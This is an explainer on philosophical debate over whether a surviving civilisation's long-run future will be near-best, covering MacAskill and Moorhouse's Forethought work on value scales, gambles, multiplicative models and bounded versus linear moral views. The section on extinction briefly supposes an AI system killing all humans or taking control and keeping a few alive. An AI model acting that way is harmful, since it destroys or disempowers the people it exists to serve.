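# Cosmic optimism and the pessimistic view of how good the long-run future will be

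## What the two views say and how the value of a future is measured

Cosmic optimism is the view that a civilisation that avoids catastrophe will very likely come to hold correct moral values, act on them, and end up with a future close to the best it could achieve. The pessimistic view is that the expected value of such a civilisation's future is only a small fraction of that of the best one. Both are views in ethics and the theory of value about the very long run, after the dangers of the present century are over.

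Philosophers care about the disagreement mainly because it bears on what to do now. If optimism is right, someone who wants the far future to go well can concentrate on ensuring that humanity survives, since the future will then go well more or less on its own. If the pessimistic view is right, survival adds much less value than it seems to, and changing what kind of civilisation survives may do a great deal of good.

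The pessimistic view is about how far the future will fall short of the best possible one. It does not imply that the future will be bad, so its name is slightly misleading. The philosopher William MacAskill, who holds the view, said in an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that if well-meaning people of today permanently fixed their present, unexamined values in place, the result would "still be a good future, but an enormous loss of potential". On the whole, he expected the future to be better than nothing, because some people pursue good things for their own sake and almost nobody pursues bad things for their own sake.

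### How much the optimist claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the optimistic idea briefly in a 2013 exchange with Nick Beckstead, another philosopher. Bostrom had argued that anyone acting for the impartial good should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, which is roughly a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Beckstead proposed an adjustment to this argument. In his reply, as quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Bostrom wrote that existential risk is a useful concept to the extent that likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. He then mentioned a reason they might: "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". (To asymptote to a line is to draw ever closer to it without quite meeting it.) Bostrom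 introduced the idea as "a thought" that is around, gave no argument for it in the reply, and applied it to "many" such civilisations, not all.

*Beyond Existential Risk* interprets the remark as a claim about a threshold. Any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value is also good enough to achieve 90% of it. The analogy is with an object passing a planet, which gravity captures if it comes close enough and which otherwise flies off. An optimist of this kind can accept that some surviving civilisations fall below the threshold, perhaps because a regime is brutal enough, and drift towards a worthless future. But the optimist denies that a decent civilisation could get stuck at 10% or 40% of possible value.

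Some people go further and drop the threshold, so that almost any civilisation that survives ends up close to the best possible future. The hard case for this view is a world dictator who never dies. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse, a researcher there, and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts were willing to accept the view even in this case. These readers thought that, under the right conditions, the dictator would work out what makes a future valuable, come to want it, and mostly bring it about. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that the dictator might learn what is good and not care. Or, if believing that something is good automatically makes a person want it, a dictator who liked his present aims could avoid finding out what is good. Someone could also believe that all surviving civilisations end up in the same place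 without being an optimist, since competition between cultures might push every society into the same mediocre form.

The most modest version of optimism covers only humans, and only under good conditions, meaning that there is no major obstacle such as an early lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. On this view, humans who reflected would come to agree about the good and act on it, while aliens and AI systems generally would not reach the same conclusions. Forethought describes this as a common position, and notes that people also hold narrower variants in which only those of the same nation or religion would agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the human-only version. They argue that if the best futures are a very narrow set, shared human preferences are too imprecise to guide everyone there, and anything strong enough to do so, such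 as very good arguments for the correct view, would probably guide other kinds of minds there too. They think it likelier either that beings who start with different preferences would hardly converge at all, even under good conditions, or that a fairly high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs alike would.

This modest optimism also supports a lower estimate than one might expect, because the conditions might not be met. Suppose there is an even chance that they are met, and that the future is then worth 90% of the best but otherwise almost nothing. The expected value is about 45% of the best. That is much higher than a pessimist would accept, but bolder optimists think a wonderful outcome is nearly certain.

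In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill suggested that the moral truth might be "a strong attractor". People ten thousand years from now will presumably have excellent chemistry and physics, and perhaps they will have excellent ethics for the same reason. He called this one of the strongest arguments against his own view and said he did not often hear it. Its weakness, as the dictator example shows, is that a civilisation could know what is good and do something else, whereas knowing chemistry is enough to have good chemistry.

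The future could also turn out well without convergence. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The voyage may succeed because the crew navigates well, which corresponds to society finding the right values and acting on them. It may also succeed because the island is large and close, or because the crew can send out several small boats and only some of them need to arrive. Cosmic optimists expect success through good navigation. Someone who thinks the island is enormous, meaning that a wide range of futures would be near-best, can expect a near-best future without trusting anybody's moral judgement.

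### How low the pessimists go

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls the two quantities that matter Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. Optimists and pessimists disagree about Flourishing, though they can agree completely about Surviving.

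In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put his estimate of Flourishing below 1%. Some of the arguments that later went into *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after examining them more closely he lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, as Forethought records. He and Moorhouse think those arguments are good reasons against the extreme view that Flourishing is close to zero.

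These figures are one philosopher's judgements, not measurements. Arguments alone changed them by a factor of perhaps ten within about three years, which gives some idea of how uncertain they are. Even so, they are all far below the roughly 90% that optimism requires. A person who expects the future to be worth 40% of the best is neither an optimist nor a pessimist in the sense used here.

### The scale from extinction to the best feasible future

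It is not obvious what it means for one future to be a tenth as good as another, because there is no unit for the goodness of civilisations. Moorhouse and MacAskill address this by defining the scale in terms of gambles.

Forethought assigns near-term extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. It defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If you drew ten thousand futures at random, with likelier ones turning up more often, the best of them would be about as good as a best feasible future. Something better may be physically possible, but the chance of achieving it is less than one in ten thousand.

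Every other future gets its number from a comparison. Take some future X, and consider a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction with probability 1 − p. If p is very close to 1, the gamble is better than having X for certain. If p is very close to 0, having X for certain is better, provided that X is better than extinction at all. Somewhere between lies a p at which the two are equally good, and that p is the value of X:

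value of X = (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p

A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction, and 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

A mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5, and a near-best future, or "eutopia", has a value of at least 0.9. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so going from 0.45 to 0.55 is exactly as large an improvement as going from 0.10 to 0.20 or from 0.90 to 1.

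The construction borrows a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved about individual preferences, and MacAskill applies it to an impartial ranking of prospects as better or worse. The theorem guarantees a scale of this kind if the ranking meets four conditions:

- Completeness: any two prospects are comparable, so that one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
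- Continuity: roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that no odds could balance it against the others.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.

MacAskill concedes that some reasonable moral views break these rules. A person might think that some futures can't be compared, or that there is no impartial goodness to rank them by. For that person, "a tenth as good" has no meaning, and the dispute would need to be restated in other terms.

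The scale can be used without assuming moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone prefers. MacAskill suggests that an anti-realist, who denies that there are such truths, can replace the realist's "correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. For an anti-realist, the scale is therefore relative to a particular person, and the same future may be worth 0.8 on one person's scale and 0.01 on another's.

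### Common-sense utopia and the gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a future they call Common-sense utopia as their test case. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere as they choose, and all are extremely happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose from a wide range of cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering the world, and people now bargain instead of fighting. Earth's wild places have recovered, and animals and any non-biological beings suffer very little.

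Most people would call this future a triumph. Someone who holds what Forethought calls "easygoing liberalism" wants people to have plenty and live as they like, and is not too particular about what they choose. They would give this future a value of at least 0.5. A pessimist may give it far less, because on some moral views a much larger or very differently designed future would contain far more of what matters.

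Assigning Common-sense utopia a low value commits one to preferring some very risky gambles over it. If it is worth 0.1, then an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with an 89% chance that humanity soon dies out, is better than a guarantee of Common-sense utopia. If it is worth 0.01, a 2% chance of the best feasible future is enough, so a pessimist who chooses this value must prefer a gamble with a 98% risk of extinction to a guarantee of Common-sense utopia.

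Even the much milder view that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great has an uncomfortable implication. Forethought points out that, if this view is right, we should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem truly wonderful. A eutopia is worth at least 0.9, so the gamble is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, whereas a future that falls short of mostly great is worth less than 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that, put this way, their view does not seem intuitively obvious even to them, though they end up accepting it.

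*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a more extreme choice between Common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction in the near future and a 0.1% chance of something even better. Common-sense intuition rejects the gamble, however good the better outcome might be. But rejecting it implies only that Common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.001. A person could reject it and still agree with MacAskill that a typical surviving future is worth 5% or 10% of the best. The intuition that we should refuse the 60–40 gamble, or one at 20–80, does threaten the pessimistic view.

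Some of the resistance to such gambles has little to do with how good the outcomes are. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, and people do not want to die or to lose those they love. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions straw polls in which people generally turned down a 50–50 chance of death against an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, and allows that a desire not to die may explain part of the result. Another issue is who has the right to take the gamble. MacAskill separates hoping for a gamble from choosing it. Someone can believe that the gamble has the better expected outcome, which is the only judgement the scale requires, and also believe that it would be very wrong to impose that risk on other people.

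Another part of the resistance may come from the difficulty of picturing the best feasible future, which, unlike common-sense utopia, has no description. MacAskill observes that people asked to imagine utopia will probably describe a society like ours without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of the things we already want. If they can't imagine anything better, it is no surprise that nothing seems to them worth a serious risk of losing it.

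But a person might allow for all of this, think carefully about the outcomes alone, and still prefer Common-sense utopia to the 60–40 gamble. A pessimist could not change that preference by repeating that the best feasible future is ten times better. On this scale, "ten times better" means that a gamble with a little over a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future is preferable to Common-sense utopia, so the person's considered preference already implies a different value for Common-sense utopia. To change it, the pessimist needs a moral argument about what the better future contains and why that should count for so much.

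### Reading a small fraction

Measuring futures against the best feasible one can make those with tiny scores, such as 0.01, seem barren or neutral. Moorhouse, answering questions in a 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, called this a potential "missing mood" in the framing that he and MacAskill had adopted, and he thought it would be a mistake to see such futures that way. Even without any harm or pain, our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. A future like Common-sense utopia could be far better than today, with real joy, freedom and discovery, and still score close to zero.

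Suppose, for illustration, that the best achievable future is worth 1, a future that continues present conditions is worth 0.0001, and Common-sense utopia is worth 0.01. Moving from present conditions to Common-sense utopia would multiply the value of the future by a hundred but still leave 99% of the achievable value unrealized. An optimist and a pessimist looking at the same society could each emphasize one of these facts without error.

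The expected value of the future can be low even if a great future is possible. An expected value of about 0.1 could come from a near-certainty of futures worth about 0.1, or from a one-in-ten chance of a future worth 0.9 and a nine-in-ten chance of one worth 0.01, since (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.099. People who accept the second picture think a near-best future is a real possibility. In 2022, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that such a future was "totally on the table", but also that humanity might very plausibly squander almost all the value it could achieve.

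For the same reason, a near-best future is not necessarily very unlikely just because few possible futures are near-best. Forethought uses flight as a counterexample. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers deliberately build them. Hardly any genomes of a given length code for a working wing, but natural selection produced wings more than once without anyone intending it. The rarity of near-best futures matters much less if some process reliably leads towards them. Optimists assert that such a process exists, which pessimists doubt.

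### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Writers also use "extinction", at the bottom of the scale, to mean different things. Human extinction means that no *Homo sapiens* and no descendants of ours, however altered, remain. The extinction of all Earth-originating intelligence is a larger event. If an AI system killed every human being and went on to build its own civilisation, humanity would be extinct but Earth-originating intelligence would not. MacAskill argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that it is a mistake to think of such a takeover as the end of everything, because civilisation would continue and it matters morally whether the beings the AI creates are happy or unhappy.

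The zero point of the scale is extinction, which here has to mean the end of humanity with no morally valuable successor. Whether a given successor counts is a moral question on which people disagree sharply. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasted people who think a great future must stay recognisably human in its values with those who think it must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with different kinds of beings living in it. A civilisation of thoughtful and contented machines might seem empty to the first group, but the second could think it very good and would then give a high score to a future with no humans.

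Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. *Beyond Existential Risk* says that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a catastrophe. One could occur without extinction if a stable totalitarian regime ruled the world forever, or if an AI took control, created a future of almost no value, and kept a few humans alive. Humans could also go extinct without an existential catastrophe if a worthy successor took their place.

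Which futures count as existential catastrophes depends on the meaning of "drastic". If a permanent loss of nine-tenths of humanity's potential is drastic enough, a pessimist must classify many peaceful and happy futures as existential catastrophes, possibly including Common-sense utopia. Moving those futures out of the surviving group would lower the chance of Surviving and raise the average value of the futures that remained, so the pessimistic view would start to look optimistic merely because of a change in wording. Forethought avoids this by reserving "existential catastrophe" for futures of near-zero value.

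Published estimates of risk can depend heavily on how the risk is defined. In an August 2025 forum post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill cites two estimates of the risk of extinction: about 4% from the forecasting platform Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. He compares these with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risk this century. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how dangerous the century is, but Ord also counted more kinds of failure, including those that leave people alive. The 1% figure covers only extinction, so it is not an estimate of the chance of losing everything worth having.

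## Judging how many futures would count as near-best

If most of the futures open to a surviving civilisation were near-best, optimism would not depend on moral progress. Forethought calls this possibility "easy eutopia". It calls a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures are near-best on that view, and fussy if only a narrow range are.

A view is fussy if it counts very few of the futures in which humanity survives, say under 1% when weighted by likelihood, as mostly great. This test assumes that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. The assumption matters because people who deliberately pursue what is best can achieve even a rare outcome, and whether future people will do so is a separate question.

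### Flaws that a contented society might not notice

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with the present. An opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million grave wrongs every year. A cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. Someone who cares about farm animals sees tens of billions of miserable lives a year, perhaps enough to cancel most human gains in wellbeing. These people disagree widely, but they all think that a rich and technically capable society has lost a large part of its potential value, and that most of its members are untroubled by the loss.

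Someone with an easygoing view can reply that such flaws come from scarcity and ignorance, and that abundance will fix them. So a flaw counts against easy eutopia only if it could persist in something like Common-sense utopia, where everybody is rich and free and gets most of what they want for themselves.

One is the size of the population. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times better than a flourishing solar system. The ideal might also be a vast number of beings with fairly modest lives. On a critical-level view, only wellbeing above some positive threshold adds value, and a future of happy but very short lives might even count as bad. People in a society that settled on the wrong size would have no reason to feel that anything was missing, because adding people does not make the existing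 ones better off.

If any digital beings have moral status, they would probably come to far outnumber biological ones. People might own them as they now own software, which could leave them much worse off than they might have been, even if they did not suffer. Giving them full rights might not be safe either, because if they multiplied faster than humans and each had a vote, they would soon control most of society. That would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values.

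The theory of wellbeing raises a similar difficulty. Today it makes little practical difference whether a good life consists of pleasant experiences, of getting what one wants, or of a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship, because health, money and education serve all three. A civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between these theories. It might fill the future with blissful beings who never learn or decide anything, which would be close to worthless if knowledge and autonomy are what matter, or it might use far more resources than necessary to support rich, striving lives when only bliss matters.

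Finally, the first wave of space settlement may claim nearly all the resources that will ever be available. If the fastest claimants keep what they reach, a few people with unusual priorities could end up owning most of these resources. Dividing them equally would give a great deal to people who have no use for them or would use them badly. Some environmentalists would want almost all of space left untouched, which on many other views would waste nearly everything.

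Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that on most of these questions, no choice turns out well on every reasonable moral view. They add that the inhabitants' satisfaction would be poor evidence of success, since people with enough technology could engineer themselves or their children to be pleased with mediocre circumstances.

The examples show that a future can leave people content without being highly valuable. They are weaker evidence about how many things have to go right for a future to be near-best, because no single moral view requires as many things as the list of controversies contains. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, for example, does not care whether future lives are all alike, so on that view a near-best future does not need variety.

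### Value as a product of factors

Why should one flaw spoil a future that is otherwise excellent? Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the things that make a future good may multiply instead of adding up. Their toy model gives a future a score between 0 and 1 on each of N factors, such as the treatment of digital beings or the choice of population size. Every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the factors are independent, and the value of the future is their product:

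value = U₁ × U₂ × … × U_N

When scores are multiplied, one low score makes the result low. For example, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

Because the factors are independent and each has a mean of 1/2, the mean of their product is 2^−N. With N = 5, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, around a fourteenth of the value of one at the 99.9th percentile, which is about 0.48.

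In this model, the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, has a value of about 0.64. The average future is worth about 5% of that. About 0.6% of futures are mostly great, which is below the 1% threshold for a fussy view.

The pessimistic result comes almost entirely from multiplying the five scores. If value were their average instead, the mean future would be worth more than half of the best feasible one, and most people would call the view easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with an analogy to individual lives. Someone with good health, friends and money but severe depression may be much closer to a typical level of wellbeing than to the best lives, although only one thing has gone wrong. That is plausible for depression, but it is less clear that a happy and free civilisation loses most of its value if, for example, its members are too much alike.

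Independence is also doubtful, since the same people, with the same strengths and weaknesses of judgement, may decide many of the questions. MacAskill (2025), in *How to Make the Future Better*, considers the opposite extreme, in which the factors are perfectly correlated. A single score U then determines every factor, so the value of the future is U^N, which has a mean of 1/(N + 1). For N = 5 the mean is 1/6, more than five times the 1/32 of the independent case, even though each factor's average is unchanged. The share of mostly-great futures rises from under 1% to about 13%.

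MacAskill infers from this that a single decision-maker who was slightly worse on every question could be better in expectation than many separate ones, because one person might get everything right. He finds the argument intriguing but says people should handle it with care, given the terrible record of centralised power. Anything that improves judgement generally, such as better reasoning or better institutions, would also make the factors rise together. But even if the factors were perfectly correlated, the average future would have only about 17% of the value of the best one, so correlation alone cannot justify optimism.

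The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, since no factor can fall below zero. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum have called this a major mistake, because one can easily imagine a civilisation that spreads suffering on a huge scale. If one of the five factors ranged evenly from −1 to 1, the mean value would be zero. Letting several factors go negative would give nonsensical results, since two negative scores multiply to a positive one. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left negative futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them very unlikely.

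The researcher Carl Shulman raised another objection in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a forum summary of the argument ("finm" is Moorhouse). If the value of the future depends on very many factors, fixing one leaves the others wrong. With 100 factors, the mean value of the future is about 10^−30, and perfecting one factor only doubles it. Shulman concluded that worlds in which things tend to go right together contain far more of the value at stake, so there is little point in making small improvements to extremely fragile worlds.

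MacAskill accepted this for 100 factors but not for five. With five, perfecting one raises the mean from 1/32 to 1/16, a gain of 3 percentage points in raw value, and there is some chance that society has already got the other four right. The number of factors is therefore very important, but nobody has a principled way to count them. "Attitudes to digital beings" could be one factor or ten, depending on how finely one divides it.

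### Views on which value keeps growing with resources

An alternative to listing possible mistakes is to examine how, under different moral theories, the most value a civilisation could achieve depends on its resources. On a linear view, doubling the resources doubles the value possible. The standard example is total utilitarianism, on which happy lives add value in proportion to their number.

On linear views, a future must be vast in scale to count as near-best. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, assuming that nobody else made good use of the rest. Common-sense utopia, which stays near one star, would achieve far less.

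These views also set a strict standard for how people use the resources. On a linear view, each large parcel of matter and energy adds to the total independently of the others. Some arrangement will therefore yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. It might be the size of a planet, or it might be a brief experience of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If most other arrangements are less than half as efficient, a civilisation could settle every galaxy, fill them with free and happy people, and still fall short of a mostly-great future.

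Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a total utilitarian might care most about the chance of producing infinite value, or about bargains with distant civilisations that control more than we do. Both could have diminishing returns, since people would try the most promising approaches first. If so, a future would not need to use every galaxy to be near-best. It would still need to pursue something very specific and unusual, so it would be hard to reach by accident.

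### Views with a ceiling

Many people find the linear verdict on Common-sense utopia very hard to believe. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the same forum, MacAskill considered a similar paradise, confined to the solar system and lasting five billion years. About 10^22 stars are within reach, so on a linear view, a slightly better than one in 10^22 chance of an ideal society around all of them, with extinction otherwise, is better than the guaranteed paradise. He said this seemed to him the most problematic issue for classical utilitarianism. He thought the problem also arises with larger probabilities. It seems wrong to prefer a 10% chance of a paradise 20 times the size, with a 90% chance of extinction, but on a linear view that gamble is worth twice as much as the guaranteed paradise.

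He thought that a ceiling on value was the easiest way to make a near-best future very likely given survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* writes the simplest such theory as

V = f(total wellbeing)

where f always increases but never passes some limit. For a numerical case, take f(x) = x/(1 + x), which gives f(1) = 0.5 and f(9) = 0.9 and never reaches 1. After the first few units, further wellbeing adds very little.

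The most natural version applies f to all the wellbeing in the universe, and it behaves almost exactly like a linear view. The whole universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite, so it very likely contains very many other civilisations. Suppose that everyone else's wellbeing comes to 1 unit and that humanity can add at most a few millionths. Adding one millionth raises V by 0.00000025, and adding two millionths raises it by 1.999999 times as much. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and humanity can move the total only a very short way along this one. So doubling what humanity achieves still almost doubles its contribution, and the target is as narrow as before.

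This depends on other minds existing elsewhere in the universe. If there were none, we would be at the steep beginning of the curve and would soon reach the part where it flattens. Oddly, whether one should be easygoing would then depend on whether aliens exist. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the related objection that all such theories make the best thing to do today depend on how well ancient societies or distant civilisations fared, which seems absurd.

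An easygoing view therefore needs a ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. But if the ceiling is very high, the view is again linear in practice. If it is so low that we have nearly reached it already, we have little reason to care about the long-run future.

The result then depends on how the view combines good things with bad ones. Let g be the quantity of goods, such as flourishing lives, and b the quantity of bads, such as lives of suffering, in units that cancel one for one at small scales. Counting the two separately, and treating them symmetrically, gives

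V = f(g) − f(b)

Counting them jointly gives

V = f(g − b)

with f(−x) = −f(x) where bads predominate. Suppose that Common-sense utopia contains one unit of goods and a negligible quantity of bads, so that it is worth 0.5 and just counts as mostly great. The two methods then give:

| Future | Goods | Bads | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
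| A larger society without bads | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| A still larger one with some bads | 10 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 10^22 star systems, one of them bad | 10^22 − 1 | 1 | just under 0.50 | almost 1 |
| A million galaxies of goods, a million of bads, and one Common-sense utopia | about 5 × 10^17 | one unit less than the goods | almost 0 | 0.50 |

The fourth row gives the case behind Forethought's main argument against counting goods and bads separately. A civilisation spreads to every reachable star and uses one part in 10^22 of its resources, about one star's worth, for bad things. The value of the goods has already reached its ceiling, so the other stars cannot make up for the bad one, and the future falls just short of mostly great. With a hundred bad stars, its value would be about 0.01. One part in 10^22 of the world's present wealth, some $400 trillion, is a few millionths of a cent.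 The view is even fussier if the badness of suffering has no limit, or a much higher limit than the goodness of happiness.

One could object that the separate method is not well defined until someone decides what to count. A headache in a happy life counts among the bads if the units are moments, but not if they are whole lives. OscarD raised this objection in a comment on the summary by MacAskill and finm, adding galaxies as a third possible unit, and found separate counting quite implausible for that reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill, however, think separate counting is the more natural method.

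Joint counting gives a view that really is easygoing. A civilisation with a significant fraction of bads can still be close to the ceiling if the goods clearly outweigh them. The last row of the table shows one problem with this view. A million galaxies of misery, balanced by a million of happiness, have a net value of zero, which is no better than extinction. Adding a single Common-sense utopia around one star would make the whole mostly great, or more than halfway to the best. It is hard to believe that so small an addition could make so large a difference.

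Every view that puts a ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes can also rank an option higher even though it is worse for the universe on every measure of total goodness. Suppose that the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 1 unit of value. Option A adds 1 unit in either case, so the total is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Option B adds 2.1 units if the rest contains 0 and nothing if it contains 1, so the total is equally likely to be 2.1 or 1. B is better for the universe because both options give a 50% chance of a total of 1, but B's other possible total is 2.1 rather than 2. Applying f to the difference made, however, gives A a value of 0.5 and B an average of only about 0.34, so the view ranks A above B, which violates what philosophers call stochastic dominance.

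If a future's badness has no limit but its goodness has a low one, even a tiny chance of the worst futures can make human survival bad in expectation.

At least one easygoing view avoids the problem of the two million galaxies. OscarD proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of the population that levels off. One extra paradise hardly affects the result, because the average over all the galaxies stays near zero. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this type, and agreed that it avoids the sudden jump. He thought the other drawbacks remained, and OscarD leaned towards the linear view.

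Some reasons for a ceiling don't depend on intuitions about gambles. At the symposium Tremlett organised, David Manheim asked whether many nearly identical lives are worth as much as very different ones. If not, a limited number of people could achieve most of the possible value. Lukas Gloor observed that the life goals of people alive today mostly don't require many resources, so a future that satisfied them would score well on any view that gives them substantial weight. Tyler John, a philosopher, doubted that there was a good view of this type. He thought it would be very strange to find "written in the stars" a rule that 10^12 people are wonderful and further people add nothing.

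Forethought also sets aside views on which value grows ever more slowly without reaching a ceiling. It considers them less plausible and fussier than bounded views. Some of them would still be fairly easygoing. Suppose the value humanity adds grows with the logarithm of the number of star systems it uses well, and ignore anything bad. A civilisation filling one galaxy, or about 5 × 10^11 stars, would achieve ln(5 × 10^11)/ln(10^22), or about 53% of the maximum. That future would be mostly great despite using only one 20-billionth of the resources. Using those resources inefficiently would also lose much less value than on a linear view.

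Easygoing views are a minority of the types in the classification, and each has serious problems. That doesn't mean they deserve little credence, because the linear view has the problem that led people to consider ceilings. MacAskill said at the symposium that all the options were "really problematic" and that he had no positive view he was excited about. A reader who finds the 10^22 gamble less believable than a strange way of adding up galaxies can reasonably still hold an easygoing view.

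### How much better the best uses of resources are

On a linear view, the case for a narrow target depends on how efficiently different uses of resources produce value, as well as on scale. If ordinary happy lives produced nearly as much value from the same resources as anything else, a civilisation could achieve most of the possible value by spreading such lives widely. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely because they expect the value of different uses of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases far exceed the rest, as with wealth or city sizes.

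Moorhouse and MacAskill draw some of their evidence from unusual experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described moments of epileptic bliss as worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating. They also cite a survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy that asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense as the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that uncertainty itself fattens the tail. If you don't know whether the best uses are 2 or 2,000 times better than typical ones, you have to give some probability to very large differences.

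*Beyond Existential Risk* examines a much stronger claim, which it calls Extremity of the Best. The claim compares the efficiency, or value per unit of resources, of two groups of uses that future people are likely to make of resources. The first group contains the uses that come within 90% of the efficiency of the very best. The second contains all uses with positive value, except those that come within 90% of the efficiency of the 99.9th percentile. Extremity of the Best holds that the second group's average efficiency is less than a thousandth of the first's. If so, a civilisation that did not aim for almost exactly the right thing would have a future worth close to nothing compared with the best.

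The paper leaves this claim open. As evidence against it, the paper notes that our perception of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and cites some indication that pleasant feelings do too. This pattern makes extreme pleasures rarer, but it might hold within each kind of experience while some kinds are still vastly better than others. The paper also describes a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of neutral existence. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years. Most people would probably choose the first option, or at least hesitate, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had.

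People may be unable to imagine joys as intense as our worst pains. Humans did not evolve for wellbeing, and natural selection would have favored making agony easier to produce than rapture, because a person can lose all chance of reproducing in a minute but cannot gain anything comparable so quickly. Minds with a different history might have such joys. If what matters is something other than pleasure, such as the appreciation of beauty, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is worth as much as seeing a thousand ordinary sunsets.

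The 2025 essay and the 2026 paper can both be right. A linear view is fussy if most likely uses are less than half as efficient as the best, whereas Extremity of the Best requires a thousandfold gap. If typical uses were a tenth as efficient as the best, a civilisation that settled every galaxy without much moral care would have a future worth about 0.1. That supports the pessimistic view, but it is a hundred times better than Extremity of the Best would allow.

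The later paper also argues that although almost all physically possible arrangements of matter are worthless, this doesn't make a worthless future likely, because people won't choose among those arrangements at random, just as engineers don't shape metal at random. The survey result is far too weak to settle either question, since a factor of two between a person's two most intense experiences is compatible with a modest gap or an enormous one.

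### Averaging across moral theories

Someone who is unsure which moral view is correct might try to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three versions of utilitarianism, each with a credence of one-third. They differ in whether goodness and badness have limits:

| Theory | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
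| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Limits on both | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Limit on goodness only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The average value of Common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, which makes it a mostly-great future. An easygoing person could therefore argue that even a one-in-three chance of the linear view changes little.

But the calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every theory. Each theory fixes only the sizes of its own gaps relative to one another, so setting extinction to 0 and the best feasible future to 1 is a choice of notation. MacAskill called it "a big mistake" to treat that choice as a comparison of what is at stake. If the gap were ten times as large on the theory without limits, Common-sense utopia would be worth only about 0.13 of the best feasible future on average. If it were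 a hundred times as large, the figure would be about 0.016.

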